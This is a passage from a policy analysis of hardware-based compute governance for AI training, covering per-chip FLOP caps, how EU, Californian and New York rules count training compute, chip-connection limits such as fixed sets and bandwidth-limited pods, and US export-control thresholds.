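Even without an indicator of which chips are working together, a regulator can tell that total compute is below the limit if all the chips combined could not reach it.

The factor u is never larger than 1, so the total for any run is at most the sum of all the operation counts. If there are n chips and each of them stops after c operations, then:

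C(r) ≤ Σ_i Σ_t w(i, t) ≤ n × c

The regulator only has to choose c so that n × c is below the limit. This really does turn a guarantee about each chip into a guarantee about every training run, and it needs no information about networks, owners or purposes. It does depend on four conditions:

- **The meters are honest.** No chip can undercount its work or run past its cap. A small number of failures can be enough to break the limit. An H100 running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for a year performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so if 1,000 chips out of 100,000 escaped their caps, those 1,000 could exceed 10^25 FLOP in a year by themselves.
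- **The regulator counts every chip once.** The number n has to include every chip that could join the run, so unregistered chips break the bound. So does a chip that can draw two allowances under two identities. Counting one company's chips is not sufficient either, because, as Shavit notes, several owners could each contribute a small share of their chips to a joint run.
- **Nothing comes in from outside.** The sum starts at zero. If the owner loads a model that other chips have already trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the capped chips need to add only 2 × 10^24 to reach 10^25. Petrie and Aarne warn that the results of an earlier or parallel workload could also be hidden in what looks like ordinary training data.
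- **The caps cover a common period, at least as long as the run.** With caps that reset every month, a run that lasts a year can use twelve allowances. Even a 30-day run can use two if it starts in the middle of the month.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes tamper-proof caps on the FLOP of each chip, but warns that an owner could split a large training run into many smaller ones that each stay under the cap. It suggests central licence servers or limits on cluster size as possible remedies. The warning holds if the regulator sets the cap without considering how many chips the owner has. If the regulator instead calculates the cap by dividing the total limit by the number of chips, all the smaller runs use up the same overall allowance. Splitting the run would then get around the limit only if the owner could add chips or wait for the caps to reset.

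Cluster size cannot be calculated by a similar multiplication. Chips with two neighbours each can form a ring of any length, so limiting the number of neighbours each chip has does not limit the number of chips in the cluster.

### The price of not knowing who works with whom

Caps of this kind waste most of the chips' capacity. To make sure that nobody can use 100,000 chips to put more than 10^25 FLOP into a single model, the regulator can allow each chip only 10^20 FLOP. A chip running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second uses that up in a little under three days. If the caps cover a year, the chips then stand idle for the other 362 days. Running all year, they could have performed about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the caps leave more than 99% of their capacity unused.

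The allowance shrinks as the number of chips grows. The table shows how long each chip could run at the same speed under three limits. The lowest is the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. The other two are the European and Californian thresholds, treated here as if they were bans.

| Chips under the cap | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^26 FLOP |
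|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Shavit assumed there would be ten million AI chips in the world a few years after 2023. A regulator who wanted to rule out a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere among them, and had no other information, could let each chip work for at most 42 minutes.

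The cap would mostly burden people who are far below the limit. With 100,000 chips under the cap, a customer who rents 100 of them would have to stop at 10^22 FLOP in total, a thousandth of what the rule is meant to allow. Chips that answer users' questions would also stop after three days. The method looks much more reasonable for a small stock of chips. A regulator that wanted to keep 1,000 chips below a total of 10^25 FLOP could let them run for more than nine months.

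A regulator can set looser per-chip caps if it knows how many chips work together. If it could be sure that no run used more than 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, it could allow each chip 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^20, or 289 days of work instead of three. This assumes that groups of chips cannot pass models to each other, since otherwise a second group could continue where the first stopped. Raising the cap a hundredfold is a strong reason to look for ways to limit connections between chips, even though such limits do not measure computation.

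### Moving the allowances around

Equal caps waste more allowance than necessary, because some chips will have some left over when others have run out. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) addresses a similar problem in distributed databases: how computers in different places can keep a sum within a limit without consulting each other before every change.

The main example is two military bases with 80 aircraft each, which together must always keep at least 100. Each base gets its own minimum of 50, so the total can't fall below 100 as long as both respect their minimums. Each base can then send away 30 aircraft without telephoning the other before every departure, which would be slow and would fail when the line is down.

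The minimums can also change if they do so in a safe order. If one base needs to go down to 40, it first asks the other to raise its minimum to 60, and lowers its own only after the other confirms the increase. The two minimums therefore never total less than 100. If the message gets lost, the bases keep more aircraft than they have to, but they do not break the rule. The method also works for three or more sites, but a site that gives up some room has to say which of the others may use it.

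For AI chips, the limit is a maximum instead of a minimum, so one chip's cap would have to be lowered before another's could be raised. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 chips are lightly used, and the cap on each is lowered from 10^20 to 10^19 FLOP. The other 1,000 chips could then perform about 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, which is 260 days of work, and the total for all the chips would still be below 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could do this by issuing licences with higher caps only after the licences with lower caps had taken effect.

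In the database case, an aircraft can return to its base, but a FLOP that a chip has used is gone for the rest of the period. Moving allowances between chips doesn't increase the total, so 100,000 busy chips would still average only three days' work each. Computers in the protocol are independent, and one can refuse a request without doing any harm, but it must not raise its own cap before another computer has lowered its cap. An AI chip's owner may want to do exactly that, so the firmware would have to prevent it. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest that with more than two sites, it may be easier to let one central site decide how to divide the room. For AI chips, the licence issuer would make that decision.

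The protocol also takes its constraints as given. It works for linear constraints, in which the designer has already listed the quantities to add up and their weights. A cap on the combined work of all chips has this form, with a weight of 1 for every chip. A cap on a single training run would also have this form if someone could supply the indicator. The regulator could then give each run its own limit of 10^25 FLOP and divide it among the chips taking part, so the 100 customers with 100 chips each would no longer have to share one allowance.

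## Which computation counts towards one model

To fill in the indicator u, a regulator needs to know which work went into which model and which work is supposed to count. Existing definitions depend on factors such as who trained the model, where the data came from and whether anyone kept the results. A chip records none of these, and it usually doesn't hold the whole model either.

### What a chip holds of a model

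When 100 H100s share a 70-billion-parameter model, as in the earlier example, each chip stores about 700 million parameters, which take up about 11 gigabytes. These might be a few layers or slices of several matrices, depending on how the engineers divided the work.

The weights also change at every step. If each step processes 10 million tokens, a run of 25 trillion tokens produces 2.5 million sets of weights, one per step. Engineers save some of these to disk as checkpoints so that they can restart the run after a failure. They can restart it on other chips, in another building, with twice as many machines and a different division of the layers, so none of the hardware has to stay the same throughout the run.

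### What a fingerprint of the weights identifies

An inspector could keep track of a model by hashing its weights. A hash identifies a checkpoint very reliably, so the inspector could use it to confirm that the file a company tested is the file it released. Hashing works much less well for tracking a model whose weights change.

A single training step changes the hash completely, and comparing the old and new hashes doesn't show that the checkpoints are related. Changes with no practical effect also produce a new hash. An engineer can swap two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, and the model will still give the same answers. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 changes its behaviour only slightly. An owner who wants to hide where a model came from can therefore change its hash with almost no computation.

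The same hash can also result from very different histories. If one company uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model and publishes the weights, a second company can download them and have a file with the same hash, though its chips have done no training. The final weights do not determine how many steps produced them, how many attempts the developer discarded, or who wrote the training data. To record a model's history, someone would have to sign a statement for each checkpoint that links it to the next and includes the work done in between.

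### How the rules define a model and its computation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under their definition, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the first long run that gives it general abilities, and everything the provider later does to it counts as part of the same model, even after release. Other rules apply when a different company modifies the model, so the same operations on the same weights can count towards the old model or a new one, depending on who ordered them.

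The guidelines also give "training compute" two meanings. For models below the systemic-risk class, it covers only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model belongs in that class, providers use a cumulative total, which as a general rule includes "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". They have to estimate this total before pre-training starts, whereas a meter measures only computation already done. They also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass 10^25 FLOP.

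The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts computation from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". It does not mention synthetic data, distillation, merging or failed experiments.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a wider count that would include everything a developer spends upstream of the final system, because developers can otherwise move work into categories that nobody counts. The count would exempt openly available resources that the developer obtained for free, and activities that only reduce risks to society. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others could audit.

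The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can revise them. The main amendment to the AI Act since then, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its published summary lists delays for high-risk systems, a ban on systems that generate certain sexual images, and simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but no change to how training compute is counted. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the same month, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the criterion for a general-purpose model.

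### Resumed runs

A pause does not change the European total, because under the hardware method the provider calculates the computation for each period in which the number of chips is constant and adds up the results. California's act does not define "training run", but a restart after repairs is unlikely to count as a new one. Even if it did, the later part would probably be a material modification, so its computation would still count.

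Whether to count training steps lost in a crash is less clear. Suppose a run crashes at step 50,000 and restarts from a checkpoint saved at step 49,000. The chips do the last thousand steps twice, and the first attempt does not affect the final weights. The Commission does not mention this case, though its general rule suggests that the lost work need not count. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches of training.

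Recomputation also makes an operation counter's reading differ from the Commission's total. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. Doing this for the whole model adds roughly one forward pass, so a chip performs about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The Commission doesn't count the extra two, so an accurate operation counter would read about a third higher than the legal total.

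### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In Europe, how its computation is counted depends on who does the fine-tuning. If a provider has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and uses another 2 × 10^24 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider has to notify the Commission.

An unrelated company that does the same fine-tuning becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, here 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning uses 2 × 10^24, so by this test the modified model has no provider, even though it has now received more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says it set the threshold high deliberately, so that most companies that adapt models are not treated as providers.

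The result of the test depends partly on computation done on other people's chips. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an openly downloadable Chinese model. The project never used more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at once, and the final run took three weeks. At a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second each, 368 B200s could have performed at most 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Whether this is more than a third of the original model's computation depends on how much went into training Qwen3.5.

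If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it isn't. A modification the size of the Thomson run, which would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, is well below the first limit and well above the second.

California's act appears to count the original training run towards the model, no matter who carried it out. But it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model may therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

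Some proposals set a separate limit for further training instead of adding it to the computation already used to train the original model. The vetoed Californian bill SB 1047 would have covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, two of which treat post-training separately. With a separate limit, the regulator doesn't need to know how much computation the earlier run used, but still has to know that the chips started from a trained model.

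### Reinforcement learning on separate chips

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the training software makes the better answers more likely. Developers often divide this work between two pools of chips. One pool only generates answers, using the same kind of software that serves customers, and the other updates the model's weights.

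Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the computation if the model trains on every token it generates, and 77% if it generates ten tokens for each one it trains on.

The Commission's cumulative total should include the computation used to write the answers, since they are unpublished synthetic data that improve the model. The narrower definition excludes this computation because the chips in the first pool don't update any parameters. California counts "reinforcement learning" without specifying which parts, though the natural reading covers both pools. The grader is often a model too, and the Commission excludes the computation used to train it. The guidelines don't say whether running the grader counts.

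A chip in the writing pool does the same work as a chip answering customers' questions. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute-threshold regime imposes duties on inference, so the work can trigger duties under these regimes only if it is classed as training.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use models to write training text in advance. If the text isn't publicly accessible, the Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including the computation spent on text the developer threw away. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the computation for all 100 counts.

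If synthetic text is public, the computation used to generate it doesn't count, because the text may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own synthetic data. Casper and colleagues foresee a similar trick with open resources in general, and suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer released within, for example, the six months before the project began. California's legislation doesn't address synthetic data.

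Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. The Commission counts the computation used to generate those outputs, as it does for other unpublished synthetic data, but not the computation used to train the teacher. The draft guidelines had included the teacher's training, which Casper and colleagues welcomed, but the Commission dropped it late in the process. They think a standard that leaves teachers out may be of little use. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which it partly learned.

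Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation rule and followed California's definition.

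If a student's total leaves out its teacher, it can be far smaller than the computation behind the student's abilities. Counting the teacher also causes problems, so leaving it out is a reasonable position. A company that distils dozens of small models from one very large one would have to add the large model's full total to each, even to one that only sorts email. A company that buys outputs from a competitor may also not know how much computation trained the teacher. Casper and colleagues accept estimates in such cases, and they recommend a separate threshold for cost, since the developer at least knows what it paid.

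### Merged models

Developers can sometimes combine two models with the same structure by averaging their weights. For 70 billion parameters this takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which an H100 at peak speed can do in less than a thousandth of a second. The Commission nevertheless counts the computation that trained both models towards the merged model's total. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, that total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the meters on the chips that did the merging record almost none of it.

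Adding up the computation behind a merged model is harder when the models it combines share a base. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, fine-tunes two copies with 10^24 each, and averages their weights. Counting the base once gives 8 × 10^24, while adding the two fine-tuned models' totals gives 1.4 × 10^25. The guidelines don't specify which to use, though counting the same operations twice would be odd. Either way, the provider needs to know what both models were built from, as well as their totals.

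California's act doesn't mention merging, though merging might count as a material modification. *Beyond Training*, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, lists several ways around thresholds. One is reusing components of existing models, as merging does. The others it names are fine-tuning a smaller model, expanding a model, and using more computation at inference.

### Failed and exploratory runs

The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through what people learned from it. The exclusion covers exploratory research that leads to better training methods, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. The difference between a failed experiment and discarded samples is small. If a developer generates a million documents and keeps ten thousand, the computation for the whole million counts, but if it decides the batch is worthless and deletes everything, that computation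 does not have to be counted.

California's act doesn't mention experiments. Casper and colleagues would count work that the final model didn't strictly need, but they concede that basic research useful for many later models is a grey area.

Developing a model can cost far more than its final run. Chen and colleagues put the final run of the larger Thomson model at under $450,000 and total development at about $40 million. The second figure includes salaries and payments to outside experts, so it doesn't measure computation, but most of the money went on reusable research, infrastructure and experimentation.

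### One project, three totals

Suppose a company wants to build a model with 100 billion parameters. As the teacher, it uses a private model it already has, with 400 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 3 trillion tokens of text. The company keeps 1 trillion of them, adds 11 trillion tokens from other sources, and pre-trains the new model on all 12 trillion. For reinforcement learning, the new model generates another 3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together update the weights on 0.5 trillion tokens. Small experiments along the way use 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

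At six operations per parameter for each training token, and two for each token written, the totals are as follows, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Work | Parameter updates only | Commission's cumulative total | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Writing answers for reinforcement learning | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
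| Writing synthetic data | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Experiments | – | – | 2.0 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 36.0 |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **10.5** | **48.5** |

The European threshold is 10 in these units. The project is below the threshold if only parameter updates count, just above it by the Commission's cumulative method, and at nearly five times the threshold if the teacher counts. If the company published the synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall to 8.1. If the teacher were an open model from another company, the total under the principles of Casper and colleagues would fall to 12.5. Neither change would alter the operations used to train the new model.

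The Commission also allows a 30% margin of error on the reported figure, so an acceptable estimate of a true total of 10.5 could be anywhere from 8.1 to 15.

### What a meter would have to know

Even a perfect meter on every chip in this project could not produce the Commission's total of 10.5. It could measure how many operations each chip performed, and perhaps show whether they looked like generating text or training. Applying the definition also requires knowing whether the company published the synthetic text, whether an experiment's results went into the model or only into a researcher's notes, and whether the weights loaded onto the chips came from the same company.

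A later decision can also change what counts. A company might have one model answer 10,000 difficult questions and another grade the answers. If the company only wants to know how good the first model is, this is an evaluation, and the Commission doesn't count it. If the company saves the answers and trains on the best ones six months later, the same computation becomes synthetic data generation, which does count.

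Regulators could choose a definition that is easier to meter. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests treating a customer's total computation as an upper bound on any single job. A law could apply its threshold to that total, but it would then cover many companies that train nothing large. Casper and colleagues mention regulating developers or families of similar models instead of individual models. This would avoid some arguments over where one model ends, but regulators would still have to find out which chips belonged to the developer and what the developer had bought or downloaded from others.

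California may move in this direction. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions, considering among other factors whether outsiders can verify who is covered. At present they mostly can't. Ansari finds that the existing thresholds rely on figures that companies report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them or to detect distillation and undisclosed runs. The EU's AI Office does, however, have the power to request information from model providers, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

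Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that much of the work of verification is identifying the models, data and code that a developer used. A chip's signed count can help check a developer's account of them, but the developer has to supply the account.

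## Limits on which chips may be connected

Regulators need less information about which computation belongs to which model if the hardware prevents fast communication between groups of chips. If chips can exchange data quickly only within groups of 100, nobody can easily use 10,000 of them for one training run, whatever the owner says they are for. Several proposals therefore guarantee limits on the links between chips instead of on the work each chip does.

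### Fixed sets

A fixed set is a group of AI chips that can communicate at full speed with one another but only very slowly with anything else. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in RAND's January 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, each chip is authorised in advance to connect only to the other chips in its group. In effect, the manufacturer approves the group before the owner first switches it on. A root of trust protects the arrangement. The chips check for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find one.

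A fixed set avoids the problem of the ring, in which 10,000 chips can work together although each connects to only two neighbours. If chip A may connect to B, and B may connect to C, then C is also on A's list, so no chain of permitted links leads out of the set. Each chip only has to reject connections to chips that are not on its list to keep the cluster from growing beyond the set.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version, the adjustable cap. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its partners and refuses to communicate with more than a certain number of them. A regulator could raise or lower that number after the sale. Taken literally, such a cap doesn't limit the size of the cluster, as the ring shows. The regulator would also have to make the lists of partners closed, which would produce a fixed set with editable membership.

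The list of chips in a pod has to be editable anyway, because chips break. Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have such a fault about every seven weeks, and would shrink over time if it couldn't accept replacements. But someone has to authorise each replacement, and an attacker could try to use the same procedure to add extra chips. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question.

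They also point out that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. This makes fixed sets more fragile than caps on operations, which an attacker has to defeat on every chip whose extra work they want. With 10,000 chips in 100 pods, compromising one chip in each pod, or 1% of the total, might be enough to join all the pods. Data could also leave a pod through the server's ordinary processor. That route is slower, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to slow it further.

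Fixed sets have nevertheless become a standard item in policy proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists them alongside operation caps and offline licensing. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would let buyers in some less trusted countries have more American chips, up to around 1,700, if the chips carried a "High Security" certificate. It includes fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the possible security features. If 1,700 H100s could all work together at 40% of peak speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in under six months.

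### Pods with a slow line to the outside

A fixed set has to be designed into the chips. For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart propose putting the restriction in the network equipment instead. Inside a pod of perhaps 128 chips, links run at 400 Gbit/s or more. All traffic in and out of the pod goes through a device with a physical switch that allows either normal speed or about 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), far slower than a home internet connection.

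The proposal relies on a difference between training and inference. Pods that train one model by splitting the data have to exchange gradients for every parameter. A pod that answers users' questions only takes in and sends out text, which is tiny by comparison. Scher and Thiergart work through the numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained with 128 H100s per copy:

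- **Gradients.** At 16 bits each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, and a training step lasted 6.2 seconds. Each pod therefore has to send about 131 gigabytes per second, and receive as much.
- **Text.** Measurements on 16 GPUs suggest that 128 could read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, which is generous, that is 85 kilobytes per second.

The gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. Low-communication training reduces this requirement, so Scher and Thiergart assume that a determined developer could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. They set the limit at about a hundredth of the bandwidth that even this developer would need.

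| Traffic in each direction, for a pod of 128 H100s | Mbit/s |
|---|---|
| Gradients, exchanged at every step | about 1,050,000 |
| Gradients, with 10,000 times less communication | 105 |
| Suggested limit | 1 |
| Text inference | 0.7 |

Splitting the model by layer doesn't get around the limit either. The pods would then exchange intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. At 1 Mbit/s, they could pass on results for 12.5 tokens per second in a model with a fairly narrow connection between its layers. Compressing the data a hundredfold would raise that to 1,250 tokens per second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than the original Llama run.

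Without exceptions, the same limit would make the pods almost useless, because loading the 405-billion-parameter model into memory would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange weights during that window. At 6.2 seconds per step, however, each pod would train alone for about 28,000 steps between windows. The experiments Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges, so averaging the weights after 28,000 would probably not work well.

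Inspectors rather than chips check the arrangement. They visit at random, watch the switches through cameras, and monitor the supply of network equipment to ensure that supposedly slow cables are slow. They don't need to see the code, the weights or the data, which may be the proposal's greatest advantage for rival governments. But they must be sure that no other connection exists. A 5G phone can carry around 500 Mbit/s, and researchers had already trained a one-billion-parameter model over links of that speed, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals. They think the system could be ready in under two years.

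A government that left the agreement could easily undo the limit by flipping the switches back, and its chips would be as useful for training as before. The limit might also rule out generating images and video, which take far more data than text.

The limit also doesn't slow down a pod that generates synthetic data, because the pod produces only text, although the European Commission may count that work as part of training a model. Reinforcement learning is harder to do this way, because the chips that generate answers need regular updates of the weights. With one fast window every 48 hours, their weights could be up to two days old.

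The limit also restricts how fast a training run can go, but not how much computation it can do in total. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that reach 10^24 FLOP. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach that level in about seven and a half months, and the same number of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would reach it in a little over three. A limit on the number of chips therefore loosens with each generation of hardware, and someone still has to count the computation done over time.

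### Forming an encrypted cluster

Fixed sets and pods are groups of chips decided in advance, at the factory or by the cabling. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a way to form a new group for each job. They would pair each AI chip with a guarantee processor, a trusted processor that observes the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. In their preferred version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, and outgoing data is encrypted. A chip without the right key cannot read the data, so whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can work together.

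The protocol uses two kinds of encryption. Each device has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that device can read. This is secure but slow, so the devices use it only to share session keys, which are random secrets that encrypt and decrypt large amounts of data quickly. A cluster forms in seven steps:

1. The operator declares a graph of the network, listing every device by its unique identifier and showing which may send data to which.
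2. The guarantee processor at each device reads the graph and lists the devices to which it has to send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an external governance system that approves the request or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts that session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
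6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They can also check that the sender has approval to communicate with them.
7. They load the approved session keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data, and the job can begin.

The choice in step 3 determines whether the protocol limits anything. With central approval, every guarantee processor requests permission from the governance system to send data to its listed partners. The system returns an approval certificate along with the keys, and can attach limits on bandwidth or time. Because it receives every device's requests, it can add them up and refuse to approve a cluster of 10,000 devices. This makes it a full aggregation layer, which everyone has to trust to count correctly and keep the data confidential. It would have a record of the size and layout of every developer's clusters, and if it went offline, nobody could start a new job.

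With local lookup, each device checks its neighbour's key against a local table, so no outsider learns about the cluster. The table would normally come from the manufacturer. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the production line publish its own table, so that others can compare them. But a key's presence in the table proves only that the device is genuine. Ten thousand genuine devices can still form a ring by local lookup, because each will find its neighbour's key in the table.

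Local lookup could enforce a size limit if the designers added two checks. Each guarantee processor already reads the declared graph, so it could count the devices in it and reject a graph that is too large. It could also refuse to exchange keys with any processor that has a different graph. All linked chips would then have the same graph, so their cluster could not be larger than that graph allows. This would work without a central authority, but only if no guarantee processor is compromised. A single compromised processor could present different graphs to different neighbours, and so join two clusters that each appear to be within the limit.

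One compromised member also weakens the encryption. AI chips often send the same data to many others, so Petrie and Aarne give each sender a single session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one device gets the session key of every device that sends data to it. The attacker can then read what those senders transmit to any recipient and forge messages in their name. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their earlier messages with their private keys. This would expose forgeries but would not stop the attacker from reading the traffic or passing it to chips outside the approved group.

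Some network switches raise a different difficulty because they compute as well as forward data. Nvidia's SHARP technology, for example, lets switches add up gradients in transit, which saves the chips work. A switch can't add numbers that it can't decrypt, so it would need its own guarantee processor and would have to decrypt the gradients, add them and encrypt the result. Each chip's list might then contain only the switch. Only the switch's list would identify the other participants, and an attacker who compromised the switch could read the gradients of every chip attached to it.

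Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take only about 3% of the chip's computing power. O'Gara and colleagues note that protecting several GPUs together would probably require dedicated encryption hardware for NVLink, like the hardware on the H100's link to the main processor.

Deployment would be slow, as with other new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Replacing the network cards would be quicker, but expensive for large cloud companies, which have their own network hardware.

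### Who decides membership today

Data center operators currently use software to decide which chips work together. Nvidia's Fabric Manager configures the NVSwitches that connect GPUs, and can divide those GPUs into separate partitions. On the slower network between servers, a similar program sets up the routes and controls which machines can reach one another. A job scheduler, such as the widely used Slurm, then assigns servers to each job. Operators change these arrangements constantly for ordinary reasons, such as a new customer or a broken machine.

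This software already holds much of the information a regulator would want. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that it may be the easiest way for a cooperative operator to report a cluster's configuration. They are much less sure that it could enforce a limit, because the operator controls the software and could easily alter it. Data centers also use different network layouts and equipment from different suppliers, each with its own tools. Putting the check in hardware brings back the problem of the local view, because network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them.

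Nvidia has started to sell part of what an encrypted cluster would need. In January 2026 it presented the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, as its first product to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, including the NVLink connections. If the switches are also attested, this could give a verifier good evidence about which 72 GPUs share a protected domain.

Like the trusted execution environments on single chips, the rack keeps a customer's data private. It doesn't stop the customer from connecting it to a hundred other racks over the ordinary network, as a customer training a large model will want to do. The rack provides trustworthy identities and encrypted links, but the people who run the job decide which chips may join.

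### The American bandwidth threshold

The United States has tried to restrict AI training through the speed of a chip's links. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced export controls on advanced chips for China. According to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm Arent Fox, the rule covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than certain memory chips. That total counts both directions, so it equals 2,400 Gbit/s each way. To be covered, a chip also had to exceed a threshold for computing speed, so a fast chip with slower links remained legal to export.

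Nvidia made such a chip, the H800. It matched the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia cut its NVLink rate from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The cut did not affect the network between servers, where the H800 could still use 400 gigabits per second per chip, the same as the H100.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report, published in December 2024, gives about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, or 54 days on the full cluster. The model activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula. That is a third of the European threshold for systemic risk and more than three times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

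DeepSeek's engineers adapted the software to the slower links. They avoided splitting individual layers across chips in the usual way, which requires the most communication. They sent each token's data to at most four servers, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication, about 15% of the chip. The restriction therefore had a cost, but the chips still averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is a respectable 35% of their peak 16-bit speed. (Much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.)

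The threshold slowed each chip's fastest links but didn't limit how many chips an owner could connect. The H800 is therefore weak evidence against fixed sets, since such a loose limit could hardly have kept groups of chips apart. The chip's NVLink rate of 1,600 Gbit/s in each direction was 1.6 million times the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest for pods, and DeepSeek's servers were connected by ordinary data-center networking.

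The Bureau changed its criterion in October 2023, well before DeepSeek published its results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some uncontrolled chips offered nearly the same capability for training AI models as the controlled ones. The new thresholds use "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The rule controls any data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more, however slow its links. The H800 scores about 15,800. In reply to one comment, the Bureau says it retained the transfer rate as a parameter, but the thresholds it lists in the same document include only performance and density.

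The Bureau added a density threshold because buyers could otherwise order a larger number of small data-center chips that together would be as powerful as the restricted ones. The rule also covers chips that score as little as 1,600 if they pack enough performance into their area. This restricts the most efficient small chips, but it doesn't limit the total computing power a buyer can assemble. To match DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a buyer would need about 20,000 chips that each score just under 1,600, and the thresholds for single chips don't prevent anyone from buying that many.

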